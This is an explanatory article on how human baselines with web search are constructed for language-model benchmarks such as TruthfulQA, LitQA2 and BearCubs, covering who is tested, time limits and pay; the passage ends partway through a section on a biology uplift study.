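# Comparing language models with people who may use a search engine: how the human baselines are built and what they show

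## What a search-assisted human baseline is, with one simple case

A search-assisted human baseline is the score people reach on a test when they are allowed to search the web for answers. Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these baselines beside the models' scores for comparison. Claims that a model beats people with a search engine rest on these baselines. How informative a baseline is depends on who the people were and what they did, and test builders have made very different choices about both.

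### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that a person or a model gets right. It can be calculated in two ways because a test-taker can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying they don't know. Suppose someone faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Their accuracy is 60% over all the questions and 75% over the ones they attempted. Google's method for *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of short factual questions, combines the two figures, while the research group Epoch AI prefers a simpler single measure when it runs the same test. In August 2026 Epoch AI also began telling models not to abstain, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction.

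People and models can answer questions closed-book, from memory alone, or open-book, with sources to consult. A language model without a search tool works closed-book, however much text it was trained on. An expert has training in the field of the question. A non-expert lacks that training but may be highly trained in another field. For example, a law professor is a non-expert on a question about organic chemistry. In a cursory search, a person spends a few minutes per question on ordinary web searches and stops at the first answer that looks good enough.

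### Three uses for the same kind of score

Builders of a difficult benchmark need human scores to show that their questions are hard but answerable. If experts mostly agree on the answer, the question is probably sound. If capable non-experts with a search engine mostly miss it, the answer is probably not on the first page of results. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has "Google-proof" in its full title, a claim that only a search-assisted baseline can support. This method was standard for some years. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it obsolete, because models now score so high on GPQA and similar benchmarks that the questions no longer distinguish one good model from another.

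The score can also be compared with that of a model answering the same questions alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people should then work under the same conditions as the model, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. Few published baselines fully meet that standard, and the case below does not.

The remaining use of the baseline is as the control group in an experiment. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people a language model and another group only the internet, then compare their scores. If the internet group gets 40% of a task right and the model group gets 55%, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Because both groups are made up of people, the comparison measures how much a model helps a person, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

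When searchers make only a half-hearted effort, the questions look harder than they are, the model looks better compared with the humans, and the uplift looks larger. A builder who wants an impressive result therefore has little reason to make the searchers try harder.

### What has to come with the number

A human score depends on who answered the questions, how much time they had, what tools they could use and what motive they had to answer correctly. "Humans score 60%" could describe a doctoral student in a neighbouring field who had half an hour per question and a bonus for each correct answer, or an online worker on a flat fee who spent 90 seconds before clicking an answer. If a model scores 70%, "the model outperforms humans" is true in both cases, but beating the online worker is much easier.

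Test builders often leave these conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for its participants. This is indirect evidence here, because image questions differ from questions people can look up, but there is little reason to expect builders of search-based tests to be much more careful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how 60 language benchmarks lose their ability to rank models. They defined this loss without using human scores, partly because such scores are "often unavailable or inconsistently measured".

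*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, is one attempt to fix the reporting. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, what conditions they worked under, and how the human test differed from the model's. The last item is the most worth checking, because these differences can produce a gap between people and models that has nothing to do with ability.

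### TruthfulQA, a baseline of one

*TruthfulQA* is a good first case because it is small and well documented. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to measure how often language models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions, most of them a single sentence, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (nothing in particular), and another is what happens if you smash a mirror. They worried that a model trained to imitate text from the web would also imitate its errors, and the larger models of the time tended to give more false answers than the smaller ones.

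For the human baseline, Lin and colleagues recruited one graduate student, who received written instructions explaining the benchmark and answered 250 randomly chosen questions. The student could use the web. Of the student's answers, 94% were true, and 87% were both true and informative, meaning that they also gave the questioner relevant information. The best model setup was the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a prompt instructing it to be careful. Of its answers, 58% were true, and 21% were both true and informative.

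The student spent less than two minutes per question, according to an appendix. That is at the quick end of cursory search, and Lin and colleagues thought mistakes were likely at that pace. They do not report how many questions the student looked up. They also mention no payment or other incentive, so motive is the only one of the four conditions left unreported. Because only one student took part, we cannot tell how far the 94% figure reflects graduate students in general rather than this one.

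#### How the marking worked

The test counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would score 100% for truth, higher than the student. The second figure addresses this problem by including informativeness. On a question that has an answer, this reply scores almost nothing for informativeness, so the model's combined score would be close to zero.

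The student is 36 points ahead of GPT-3 on truth alone (94% against 58%), but 66 points ahead on answers that are both true and informative. Quoting only the first comparison gives GPT-3 credit for many refusals, which count as true.

The three authors wrote the questions and reference answers, and graded every answer, including the student's. They put each answer into one of 13 categories, each with a score between 0 and 1, and counted an answer as true if it scored at least 0.5. For example, saying that a smashed mirror will shatter into a million pieces scores 0.9, while saying that it brings seven years of bad luck scores 0. Many of these grades are matters of judgement. They marked 15 of the student's 250 answers (6%) as false. Lin and colleagues suspected that about five of those reflected a disagreement with their labels and that the rest were slips. From this and a separate check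 by a second recruit, they estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute the marking on 2 to 6% of questions. If that is right, even a very careful person would probably not have scored much above 98%, so the student's 94% was already near the highest achievable score.

#### What differed besides ability

| | Graduate student | GPT-3, careful prompt | GPT-3, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
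| Questions | 250, at random | all 817 | all 817 |
| Sources | the web | memory only | memory only |
| Guidance | written explanation of the benchmark | a short instruction and six sample answers | six sample answers |
| True | 94% | 58% | 20% |
| True and informative | 87% | 21% | 18% |

The student could search the web, but GPT-3 could not. This could matter a lot on this test because every question comes with a published source that supports the right answer. For the knuckle question, that source is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and typing the question into a search engine might well have led the student to the page the graders used. Lin and colleagues did not test a person without web access or a model with it, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to searching.

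A second difference is in the instructions, and the paper reports how they affected the model. The default prompt was a handful of ordinary trivia questions with answers. The careful prompt added instructions to read each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. Nearly all of the improvement came from noncommittal replies. There is no matching figure for the student, who knew what the benchmark was about and so presumably knew that the obvious answer was often wrong. A person in a hurry who didn't know this would probably have repeated more of the myths.

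The choice of questions also affects the comparison, to GPT-3's disadvantage. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 with the default prompt, and threw out most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's mistakes to write 380 more, which they did not test. Nobody filtered the questions by the student's answers. The result is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when one party's answers help decide which questions are kept.

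The filter lowered GPT-3's score by a fair amount with the default prompt, the setup it was aimed at. GPT-3's average truth score with that prompt was 0.21 on the whole test and 0.28 on the unfiltered questions alone, which implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones. With the careful prompt, the two averages were 0.59 and 0.60, so filtering had very little effect on the headline figure of 58%. However, the unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either, because their writers had the model's earlier failures in mind.

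Even so, the human lead is real. The 66-point gap is too wide for grading disputes to explain, and the same model did well on control questions that differed from the originals by one to three words. For example, it gave a false origin for fortune cookies but a true one for chocolate chip cookies. The control questions also show that 58% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 told the truth in general, since the benchmark was designed to find a weakness.

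#### Where the test stands now

The 2021 model scores are out of date. *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with one twenty-fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest GPT-3. Without any special technique, 58.8% of its answers were true and 89.0% were informative, for a combined score of 52.3%. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 21%, because it is the product of the two percentages, while the 2021 figure is the share of answers that were both true and informative. Calculated as a product, GPT-3's score would have been about 37%. The small model is still clearly ahead, but by roughly 15 points instead of 31.

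There are few TruthfulQA results to report for the strongest models, because their developers have moved to other tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, tabulates the benchmarks that leading developers report for their models. TruthfulQA appears in neither the table of capability tests nor the table of safety and responsibility tests, where SimpleQA is the test of factual accuracy. The previous edition (Stanford HAI, 2025) had already described TruthfulQA as having failed to gain widespread adoption. That seems a little harsh, as Akhtar and colleagues count it among their 60 widely used benchmarks. Researchers also still use its questions, for example to evaluate *CHORD* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models sometimes produce. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA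 is unsuited to this use because a model that repeats a popular error has learned its training data faithfully and not invented anything.

Parts of the answer key are also out of date. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) checked the whole set against official and other sources and updated 238 entries, 29% of the total, where correct answers were missing or outdated. Lin and colleagues have since released a revised version without the outdated questions. *DISCO* (2025) uses that version and reports that it has 791 questions. The student's 94% came from the original test, so it is not directly comparable with a new model's score on a revised version.

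It would be a similar mistake to apply the 94% to the multiple-choice version, in which the model picks an answer from a list, because the student wrote answers out in full. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no rules about the wording of the options, could in theory score 79.6% on that version without seeing the questions. The revised version offers only two answers per question, and its makers recommend that format over the old one.

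Lin and colleagues' questions cover general knowledge and call for short answers. They wrote that success on these questions would not show a model to be equally truthful in long articles or extended conversation. They also warned that strong performance does not imply that a model "will be truthful in a specialized domain like ...".

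## Deciding which people the model should be compared with

The claim being tested should determine which people the model is compared with. If a company wants to say that its chatbot answers health questions better than its customers could by searching, it needs to test a sample of those customers. If it wants to say that the chatbot can do a medical librarian's job, it needs to test medical librarians. A baseline of one graduate student, like TruthfulQA's, could support neither claim.

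### Matching the group to the claim

| Comparison group | What a model's win would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typical users | The model gets more answers right than the average user could by searching | A low bar on specialist questions |
| Paid crowd workers | The model may be able to replace cheap human labelling | Skill and effort vary with pay and screening |
| Trained searchers, such as fact checkers and librarians | The model finds and judges sources better than people who do it for a living | They may not understand a technical answer |
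| Experts from another field | The model beats general ability and a good education combined with a search engine | Readers may take it for a win over real experts |
| Experts in the field | The model may be able to do part of a specialist's work | They are expensive, and most specialities are narrow |

To compare a model with typical users, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. With a large enough sample, researchers can report the share of people a model outperforms. This is more useful than reporting that it beat the average, because it also shows how many people the model doesn't outperform, such as 40% if it outperforms 60%. Such a sample works well for questions that ordinary people might look up. But most adults would do little better than guess on graduate-level chemistry, so even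 a very high ranking there would be weak evidence that the model is good at chemistry.

Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A test builder can recruit hundreds of them in a few days, but may learn little about who they are or how hard they tried. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time beat people on six of them. Declerck and colleagues found that pay for the human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, though they could find no pay rate for one task. They suspected that poor pay explained part of the gap between people and systems. Anyone who recruits crowd workers for a search test faces the same problem, although none of these tasks involved searching and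 those systems are long out of date.

Crowd workers can do careful work. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that psychologists have closely reproduced classic experiments online, especially when they screened out inattentive participants. A low score from unscreened workers is therefore weak evidence of what crowd workers can do.

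Beating experts from another field, the comparison group used in GPQA, is impressive but easy to misreport, because "the model outperforms PhDs" could be true of a biology test taken by physicists. Comparing the model with experts in the field being tested avoids this problem and is the right choice for any claim about specialist work. But it is hard to decide how narrowly to define the field, since a biologist who studies plant roots may know little more about a human brain protein than a physicist does.

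### Search skill and subject knowledge

A person's score with a search engine depends on what they already know and how well they search. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students work on the live web. In one task, participants had to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. The site belonged to a research institute that was a front for a public relations firm. All ten fact checkers identified the firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six of the historians identified it in about six minutes, and 40% of the students did so in about seven.

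The fact checkers left the site almost at once and looked up what other sources said about it. Most of the historians stayed on it much longer, although judging sources is a large part of their job. One historian searched for the site's name with a space in the wrong place and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. But two of the ten historians worked much like the fact checkers, so a person's profession is only a rough guide to how well they search.

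Search training may matter less on tests that grade only a short final answer. When Wineburg and McGrew asked who had paid for a lawsuit, the students who found the name were slightly faster than the fact checkers (1 minute 42 seconds against 2 minutes 8 seconds on average). The fact checkers scored higher because they used better sources and confirmed what they found. Subject knowledge can also help when the question falls within the searcher's field. In *Internet or Archive?*, a follow-up on a disputed historical question, McGrew found successful approaches among both historians and fact checkers.

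*Cheater's Bowl* (He, Mao and Boyd-Graber, 2022) compared how people and computers search. In a game built for the study, 31 players from the trivia community answered hard quiz questions by searching Wikipedia. Two question-answering systems of the time, GOLDEN Retriever and IRRR, wrote search queries for the same kind of question. The players' queries averaged 2.7 words, against 7.0 for GOLDEN Retriever and 12.8 for IRRR. About 16% of the players' queries included a word that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had retrieved, which means the players were drawing on their own knowledge, while the two systems could only reuse words they had been given.

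The players were also better at giving up on a bad lead and starting again. One question asked about a man who lost a presidential election in 1930 and seized power later that year (Getúlio Vargas of Brazil). IRRR's first search returned a page about a Nigerian president. IRRR had to keep something from each set of results, so it added the Nigerian president's name to its next query and never found the right page.

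On the quiz questions, players got 56.6% right and IRRR got 44.2%. On HotpotQA, an easier set of questions that take several steps to answer, IRRR scored 79.0% and players scored 71.4%. Neither gap measures search skill alone, because players could see IRRR's suggested answers and skip quiz questions they found difficult, and He and colleagues dropped blank answers before calculating the players' scores.

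He and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which IRRR started from pages that players had found instead of searching from scratch. On 195 of the harder questions, its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 38.0%. Since the same system produced the answers both times, the improvement came from the players' searching. The test doesn't separate the players' search technique from their knowledge, though, because a few of them already suspected the answer and searched for it directly. Trivia players know more than most people, and He and colleagues chose them partly for that reason.

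### SAFE and the meaning of "superhuman"

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best chess player available. Declerck and colleagues point out that language researchers tend to use a vaguely estimated "human baseline" instead, as if everyone agreed on what it meant. A dispute over a fact-checking system from Google DeepMind shows why the choice of baseline matters.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to check long answers written by language models. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into individual facts. For each fact, it sends queries to Google Search and decides, over several steps of reasoning, whether the results support it.

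On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was right on about 3,400 of the roughly 4,500 disputed facts, and the annotators were right on at most 1,100. SAFE would then be at least 14 percentage points more accurate overall, since the two gave the same verdict on all the other facts. These figures don't show how accurate SAFE was, because both could have been wrong about facts on which they agreed.

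In the March 2024 abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues described their agents' results as "superhuman rating performance". VentureBeat reported an objection from Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, who suggested that "superhuman" might just mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The article added that readers needed to know the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods, and that a real test would use expert fact-checkers. The conference version of the paper reports the same figures, but its abstract describes the agents as outperforming "crowdsourced human annotators".

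The later wording is better because it names the people SAFE beat. Marcus's objection is also strong, because the professionals in Wineburg and McGrew's study did much better than other educated people. Even so, a comparison with crowd workers is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to replace its annotators. A laboratory with 16,000 facts to check is unlikely to hire professional fact checkers for all of them, and Wei and colleagues report that SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotators. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a similar system built today might well beat professionals too, but a comparison with crowd workers can't show whether it would.

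### PaperQA2 and the biologists

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared PaperQA2, a system from the non-profit research laboratory FutureHouse, with much stronger human opponents. PaperQA2 is an agent, meaning that a language model chooses each step, which can be searching for papers, ranking and summarising passages, following citations or writing an answer. Unlike IRRR, it can abandon a search and try other keywords. Its accuracy fell when Skarlinski and colleagues made it follow a fixed sequence of steps.

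They tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about findings in recent biology papers. The answer to each question should appear in the main text of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Every question has the option "Insufficient information to answer this question". Choosing it counts as declining to answer, except on a few questions where it is the correct choice.

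The human baseline came from nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science or were studying for one. They had up to a week to answer each 20-question quiz, and could use any online search tool and any journal their institution subscribed to. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI tools but could not enforce this. Participants earned $3 to $12 per question depending on performance, or between $50 and $100 an hour by their own estimates of their time.

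| | Nine biologists | PaperQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct, out of all questions) | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| Precision (correct, out of questions answered) | 73.8% | 85.2% |
| Declined to answer | about 8% | about 22% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 24 | about 12 |

The biologists' figures in the last two rows are estimates calculated from their average accuracy and precision. PaperQA2 and the biologists got about the same number of questions right, but PaperQA2 gave roughly half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. That is an advantage for a scientist who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

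The pay scheme may have exaggerated this advantage. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so a biologist who wasn't sure had reason to guess. PaperQA2, in contrast, was instructed to reply that it could not answer if the evidence was insufficient. The biologists might have declined more often if wrong answers had cost them money.

Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 had higher precision than these biologists, but its accuracy was slightly lower, and that difference was not significant. The laboratory's announcement, FutureHouse's *PaperQA2*, nevertheless says the system has "higher accuracy" than PhD and postdoc-level biology researchers. The questions also cover obscure findings from across biology, so the biologists were not specialists in the topics of most of them. The baseline therefore measures how well biologists can look things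 up outside their specialties. A specialist in the relevant protein or disease might do much better.

Skarlinski and colleagues deserve credit for spotting a problem that would have raised the human score. In a later round, some participants scored above 90% on questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. Some of the questions were on GitHub, and other websites had copied them, so participants could find the answers through Google. The researchers excluded the affected results. PaperQA2 doesn't use Google's web search, so the leak had not raised its score.

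### Literature search since 2024

Models have become better at this kind of task. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a version of LitQA2 that required written answers instead of multiple choice. The model got 70.3% right with ordinary web search and 78.9% with a specialised literature tool. Both scores are above the nine biologists' 67.7%, even though the biologists had answer options. However, copies of some questions were already online in 2024, so a model searching the web in 2026 might find them.

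Models and people can also be given different search tasks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that models scored below the expert baseline on every evaluation it ran from LAB-Bench, a suite of biology tests, except LitQA2. Access to the search tool PaperQA2 raised their LitQA2 scores sharply, but the testers had loaded it with all the papers that the questions came from. The biologists had to find those papers in the whole published literature.

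*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a successor, LitQA3, with 168 questions and no answer options. Search tools clearly help models on it, but the published results compare models with one another, not with people. Edison Scientific's *edison literature agent* reports that the company's system leads on LitQA3 and three related tests, but it also gives no comparison with people. These results are useful for choosing between systems, but they don't show whether any of them outperforms biologists.

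In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared a system's long-form answers to research questions with 108 answers written by other experts. They preferred the system's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% when it used a much smaller model. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) described the experts who wrote the 108 answers as PhD students and postdocs. The system did well mainly on coverage and organisation, so the 70% shouldn't be read as a measure of accuracy.

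Current systems probably beat the average biologist at looking up single findings, but the direct evidence is thinner than the headlines suggest because much of it relies on nine people who took the test in 2024.

### Choosing the people, step by step

1. **Name the population in the claim.** Write "crowd workers in the United States" or "biologists with a PhD" instead of "humans" or "experts". If the claim sounds less interesting with the real group in it, the test needs different people.

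2. **Set entry criteria that someone can check.** For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computational biology tasks, researchers required a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology, and two years of programming in Python. They checked résumés to confirm this. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team, who may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. With crowd workers, they recommend mixing in attention checks and easy questions with known answers. In their own study, these made up 10% of the trials.

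3. **Test search skill separately.** Give everyone the same few search questions from outside the subject of the main test, with the same tools. If people who do well on these also do much better on the main test, the baseline depends heavily on search skill, and a different group of equally qualified people could produce a different score.

4. **Recruit enough people to see how much they differ, and give each of them enough questions.** The nine biologists answered about 30 questions each. On so few questions, luck alone would give equally good participants scores that varied by 8 or 9 percentage points (one standard deviation). The actual figure was 12, so it is hard to say how much the biologists really differed in ability. Cowley and colleagues included 134 people in their analysis and collected 50 responses to each trial.

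5. **Record their backgrounds.** The details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires are a good start. For a search test, it's worth adding each person's speciality, their experience of searching for information at work, and which journals and databases they could open. A biologist whose university doesn't subscribe to the right journal may miss a question that a less knowledgeable colleague elsewhere can answer in a minute.

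## Setting the time and the motive to search

Two equally qualified people can get very different scores if one searches for two minutes and the other for half an hour. How long they search depends on the time budget (the minimum, typical or maximum time per question) and on what they gain by continuing. Test builders set both, so they can make a human baseline weaker or stronger without changing the people or the questions.

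### Why people stop early

A cursory search ends when the person finds a plausible answer. In a thorough search, the person then checks that answer against every detail of the question, looks for a second source, and tries other search terms if the sources disagree. This takes longer, but a long search isn't always thorough, since someone can spend 20 minutes reading pages that support a wrong first guess.

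People's first guesses are hard to change. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short descriptions of a medical problem. Participants named the three most likely diagnoses and chose how urgently the patient needed care. They then searched the internet in any way they found useful and answered again.

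Before searching, 49.8% of people had the right diagnosis among their three, and afterwards 54.0% did. Their judgement of urgency did not improve (74.5% before, 74.1% after). Most people (85.1%) stuck with their original diagnosis. Of the others, 478 switched from wrong to right, about one in five of those who started out wrong, and 268 switched from right to wrong, about one in nine of those who started out right. Average confidence was 3.8 out of 5 both before and after the search.

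The average search lasted 12.1 minutes, longer than most people would call cursory, but most participants probably searched for well under that. The margin of error on the average implies a standard deviation of about 50 minutes, so a few very long times must have raised it, perhaps because some people left the survey open.

Having to write down an answer before searching may also have encouraged people to stick with it. And since nobody answered twice without searching in between, some of the changes could be second thoughts unrelated to the search. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that people who already have an answer in mind will use a search engine to test it.

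### Three kinds of time budget

| Time budget | Likely effect on the human score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Higher, because it discourages quick guesses | People can leave the page open and do something else |
| Cap | Lower, because it cuts off slow correct answers | The result depends on a number the test builder picked |
| Free choice with a timer | Could go either way | The score depends heavily on how much people care |

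GPQA asked non-experts to spend at least 15 minutes on each question. A minimum time helps show that questions are hard to look up, because it counters the objection that nobody really tried. A time limit suits a claim about speed, such as "the model gives better answers than an analyst can in ten minutes". Readers learn most about how people normally search when participants choose how long to spend and the researchers record and publish the times.

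The time limit can determine whether people or models score higher. *VeriWeb* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of web research tasks that each require many facts from different sources. One task is to find the film with the best return on its production cost among those that grossed over $1 billion between 2020 and 2024, and then give its director, budget, box office, main filming location and highest award. The people who wrote the reference answers typically worked in sessions of one to two hours. Liu and colleagues therefore expect human performance to be very close to 100%.

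They also recruited five other people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave them 12 minutes per task, roughly the time taken by the deep research agents, which search the web at length and write up what they find. Nobody fully completed any of the 50 tasks. With partial credit, people averaged 47% on the easiest of five difficulty levels, 1% on the hardest, and about 22% overall. The best agent averaged 33%. The same benchmark could therefore be cited to show that people are nearly perfect or that they do worse than a 2025 agent.

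Neither figure is a good baseline. The 100% is an expectation that comes from treating the annotators' own answers as correct. One published answer credits Pfizer with nine newly approved drugs but lists two of them twice, so a careful second person might well give a different number and lose marks. The 12-minute figure is a real measurement, but the cap matches one agent's running time. Some of the other systems took about 40 minutes per task, so the cap is too short for comparing people with them.

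### BearCubs and the effect of a two-minute cap

*BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) gave people a free choice with a timer. It has 111 questions, each with a short answer somewhere on the live web. Reading text is enough to answer 56, while the other 55 require something else, such as watching a video, playing an online game or taking a virtual tour. One question asks what the October 2024 issue of *Tinkle*, an Indian children's magazine, teaches readers to make on page 36.

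Participants hadn't seen the questions before. They started a stopwatch when they read one and stopped it when they were confident in their answer. They could give up if they had found nothing after 15 minutes, but the longest search took 27 minutes 24 seconds. They got 94 questions right (84.7%), got 14 wrong and gave up on three. The average time was 4 minutes 46 seconds.

They also rated the difficulty of each question. They spent an average of 2 minutes 14 seconds on the ones they found easy, 5 minutes 32 seconds on medium ones and 10 minutes 52 seconds on hard ones. From these averages, we can estimate what a cap would have done:

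| | Questions | Average time | Finished in 2 minutes | Finished in 5 minutes | Finished in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 2:14 | 59% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Medium | 36 | 5:32 | 30% | 59% | 93% |
| Hard | 20 | 10:52 | 17% | 37% | 75% |
| All | 111 | 4:46 | 42% | 70% | 93% |
| Estimated human score | | | 36% | 59% | 79% |

The percentages hold if times within each group follow an exponential distribution, with many short searches and a few long ones. The share of questions finished within a cap is then 1 − e^(−cap ÷ average time). Easy questions take 134 seconds on average, so the share finished within two minutes is 1 − e^(−120 ÷ 134), or 59%. The last row is calculated by counting unfinished questions as wrong and applying the overall accuracy of 84.7% to finished ones.

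With a two-minute cap, people would run out of time on about five in six of the hard questions, seven in ten of the medium ones and four in ten of the easy ones. The human score would fall from 84.7% to roughly 36%. The cap would also change what the test measures, because people would rarely have time to finish the difficult questions, which required them to filter complicated data or know a subject such as music theory. The questions that people found easy typically involved games, images or 3D tours.

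These are rough estimates. People who know they have two minutes will hurry, or guess when time runs out, so the real drop might be smaller. The difficulty ratings also aren't independent of the times, since a question may feel hard just because it took 11 minutes.

#### How the agents compared

The best agent in the paper was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which controls a web browser with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It scored 65.8% in July 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research, which mainly works with text, scored 36.0%, and Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that also controls a browser, scored 23.4%. People clearly beat all three, but on the estimates above, ChatGPT Agent would have beaten people limited to five minutes, and Deep Research would have tied with people limited to two.

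The agents had time limits too. Song and colleagues stopped most of the browser-controlling agents after 15 minutes, but gave ChatGPT Agent 45 because it sometimes took more than 15 to find the right answer. Its correct answers took 9 minutes 16 seconds on average, about twice as long as people's (4 minutes 24 seconds). The longer limit favored the agent, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that people did better.

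People's lead over ChatGPT Agent was smaller on questions where reading text was enough. People got 46 of those 56 questions right and ChatGPT Agent got 43. On the other 55 questions, people got 48 right and ChatGPT Agent got 30.

The BearCubs leaderboard dates from July 2025 and still has ChatGPT Agent at the top, so there is no current score to compare with the 84.7%. Results on related tests suggest that the human lead has shrunk or gone. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate computers, several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for the best agents on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and describes other public browser benchmarks as near saturation. Both sets of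 tasks require the mouse and keyboard skills that the 2025 agents lacked, though neither involves searching for obscure facts.

#### What people got wrong

Most of the human errors in BearCubs came from overlooking a detail or not knowing enough about the topic. The person who answered the *Tinkle* question reached the right page of the magazine but missed the answer on it. Another, who didn't know the board game Wingspan, had to find a bird in its Asia expansion and overlooked the part about the expansion. A third found the right website for a question about a tagged snow leopard but couldn't work out which markers on the map to use and gave up.

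Song and colleagues think that more time or more knowledge would probably have led to the right answer in each case. Another minute of checking might have been enough for the magazine question. More time may not have helped with the snow leopard question if the person couldn't read the map.

### Paying people to keep looking

The people hired for BearCubs earned $2.50 per question, plus $1 for each correct answer. Because the base payment is fixed, its hourly rate falls the longer someone searches, from about $67 on an easy question to $14 on a hard one. Arabic and Chinese speakers answered questions in those languages as volunteers.

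The bonus only partly offsets this. Suppose a participant is stuck and thinks another five minutes would give an even chance of finding the answer. Continuing would earn 50 cents on average, while moving on to new questions would earn about $3.50 in the same time, at the study's average speed and accuracy. A bigger bonus wouldn't make continuing the better-paid choice, because a new question carries the same bonus and a better chance of earning it. People still spent nearly 11 minutes on the average hard question, so they either cared about more than money or had no other questions to move on to.

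The three common ways to pay people have different effects:

- **By the question.** This rewards speed and tends to lower the score, especially on hard questions. It's the cheapest scheme to run because the builder knows the total cost in advance.
- **By the hour.** This removes the pressure to rush, but a wrong answer pays as well as a right one. Some people will search carefully out of interest or pride, and others will sit out the clock.
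- **By correct answer.** This gives people a reason to check their work and should raise the score. It also rewards guessing, as it did for the biologists who competed with PaperQA2, and it makes secretly asking a chatbot more tempting.

None of the baselines in this section tested different pay schemes on the same questions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to pay an hourly wage plus a substantial bonus for correct answers, in a setting where researchers can see which websites people visit. If researchers can't supervise participants, hourly pay without a bonus may be safer, though participants would probably try less hard.

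### When 90 minutes made little difference

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people far more time than any of the baselines above. It covered eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came from Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

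Ten biology novices answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Most had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. They alternated between search without AI and access to several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each.

One of the written tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if the person picks all the true ones and no false ones.

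| Group | Time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with AI-free search | up to 90 minutes | 5.1% |
| Non-experts with language models | up to 90 minutes | 27.7% |
| Experts without language models | 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% |

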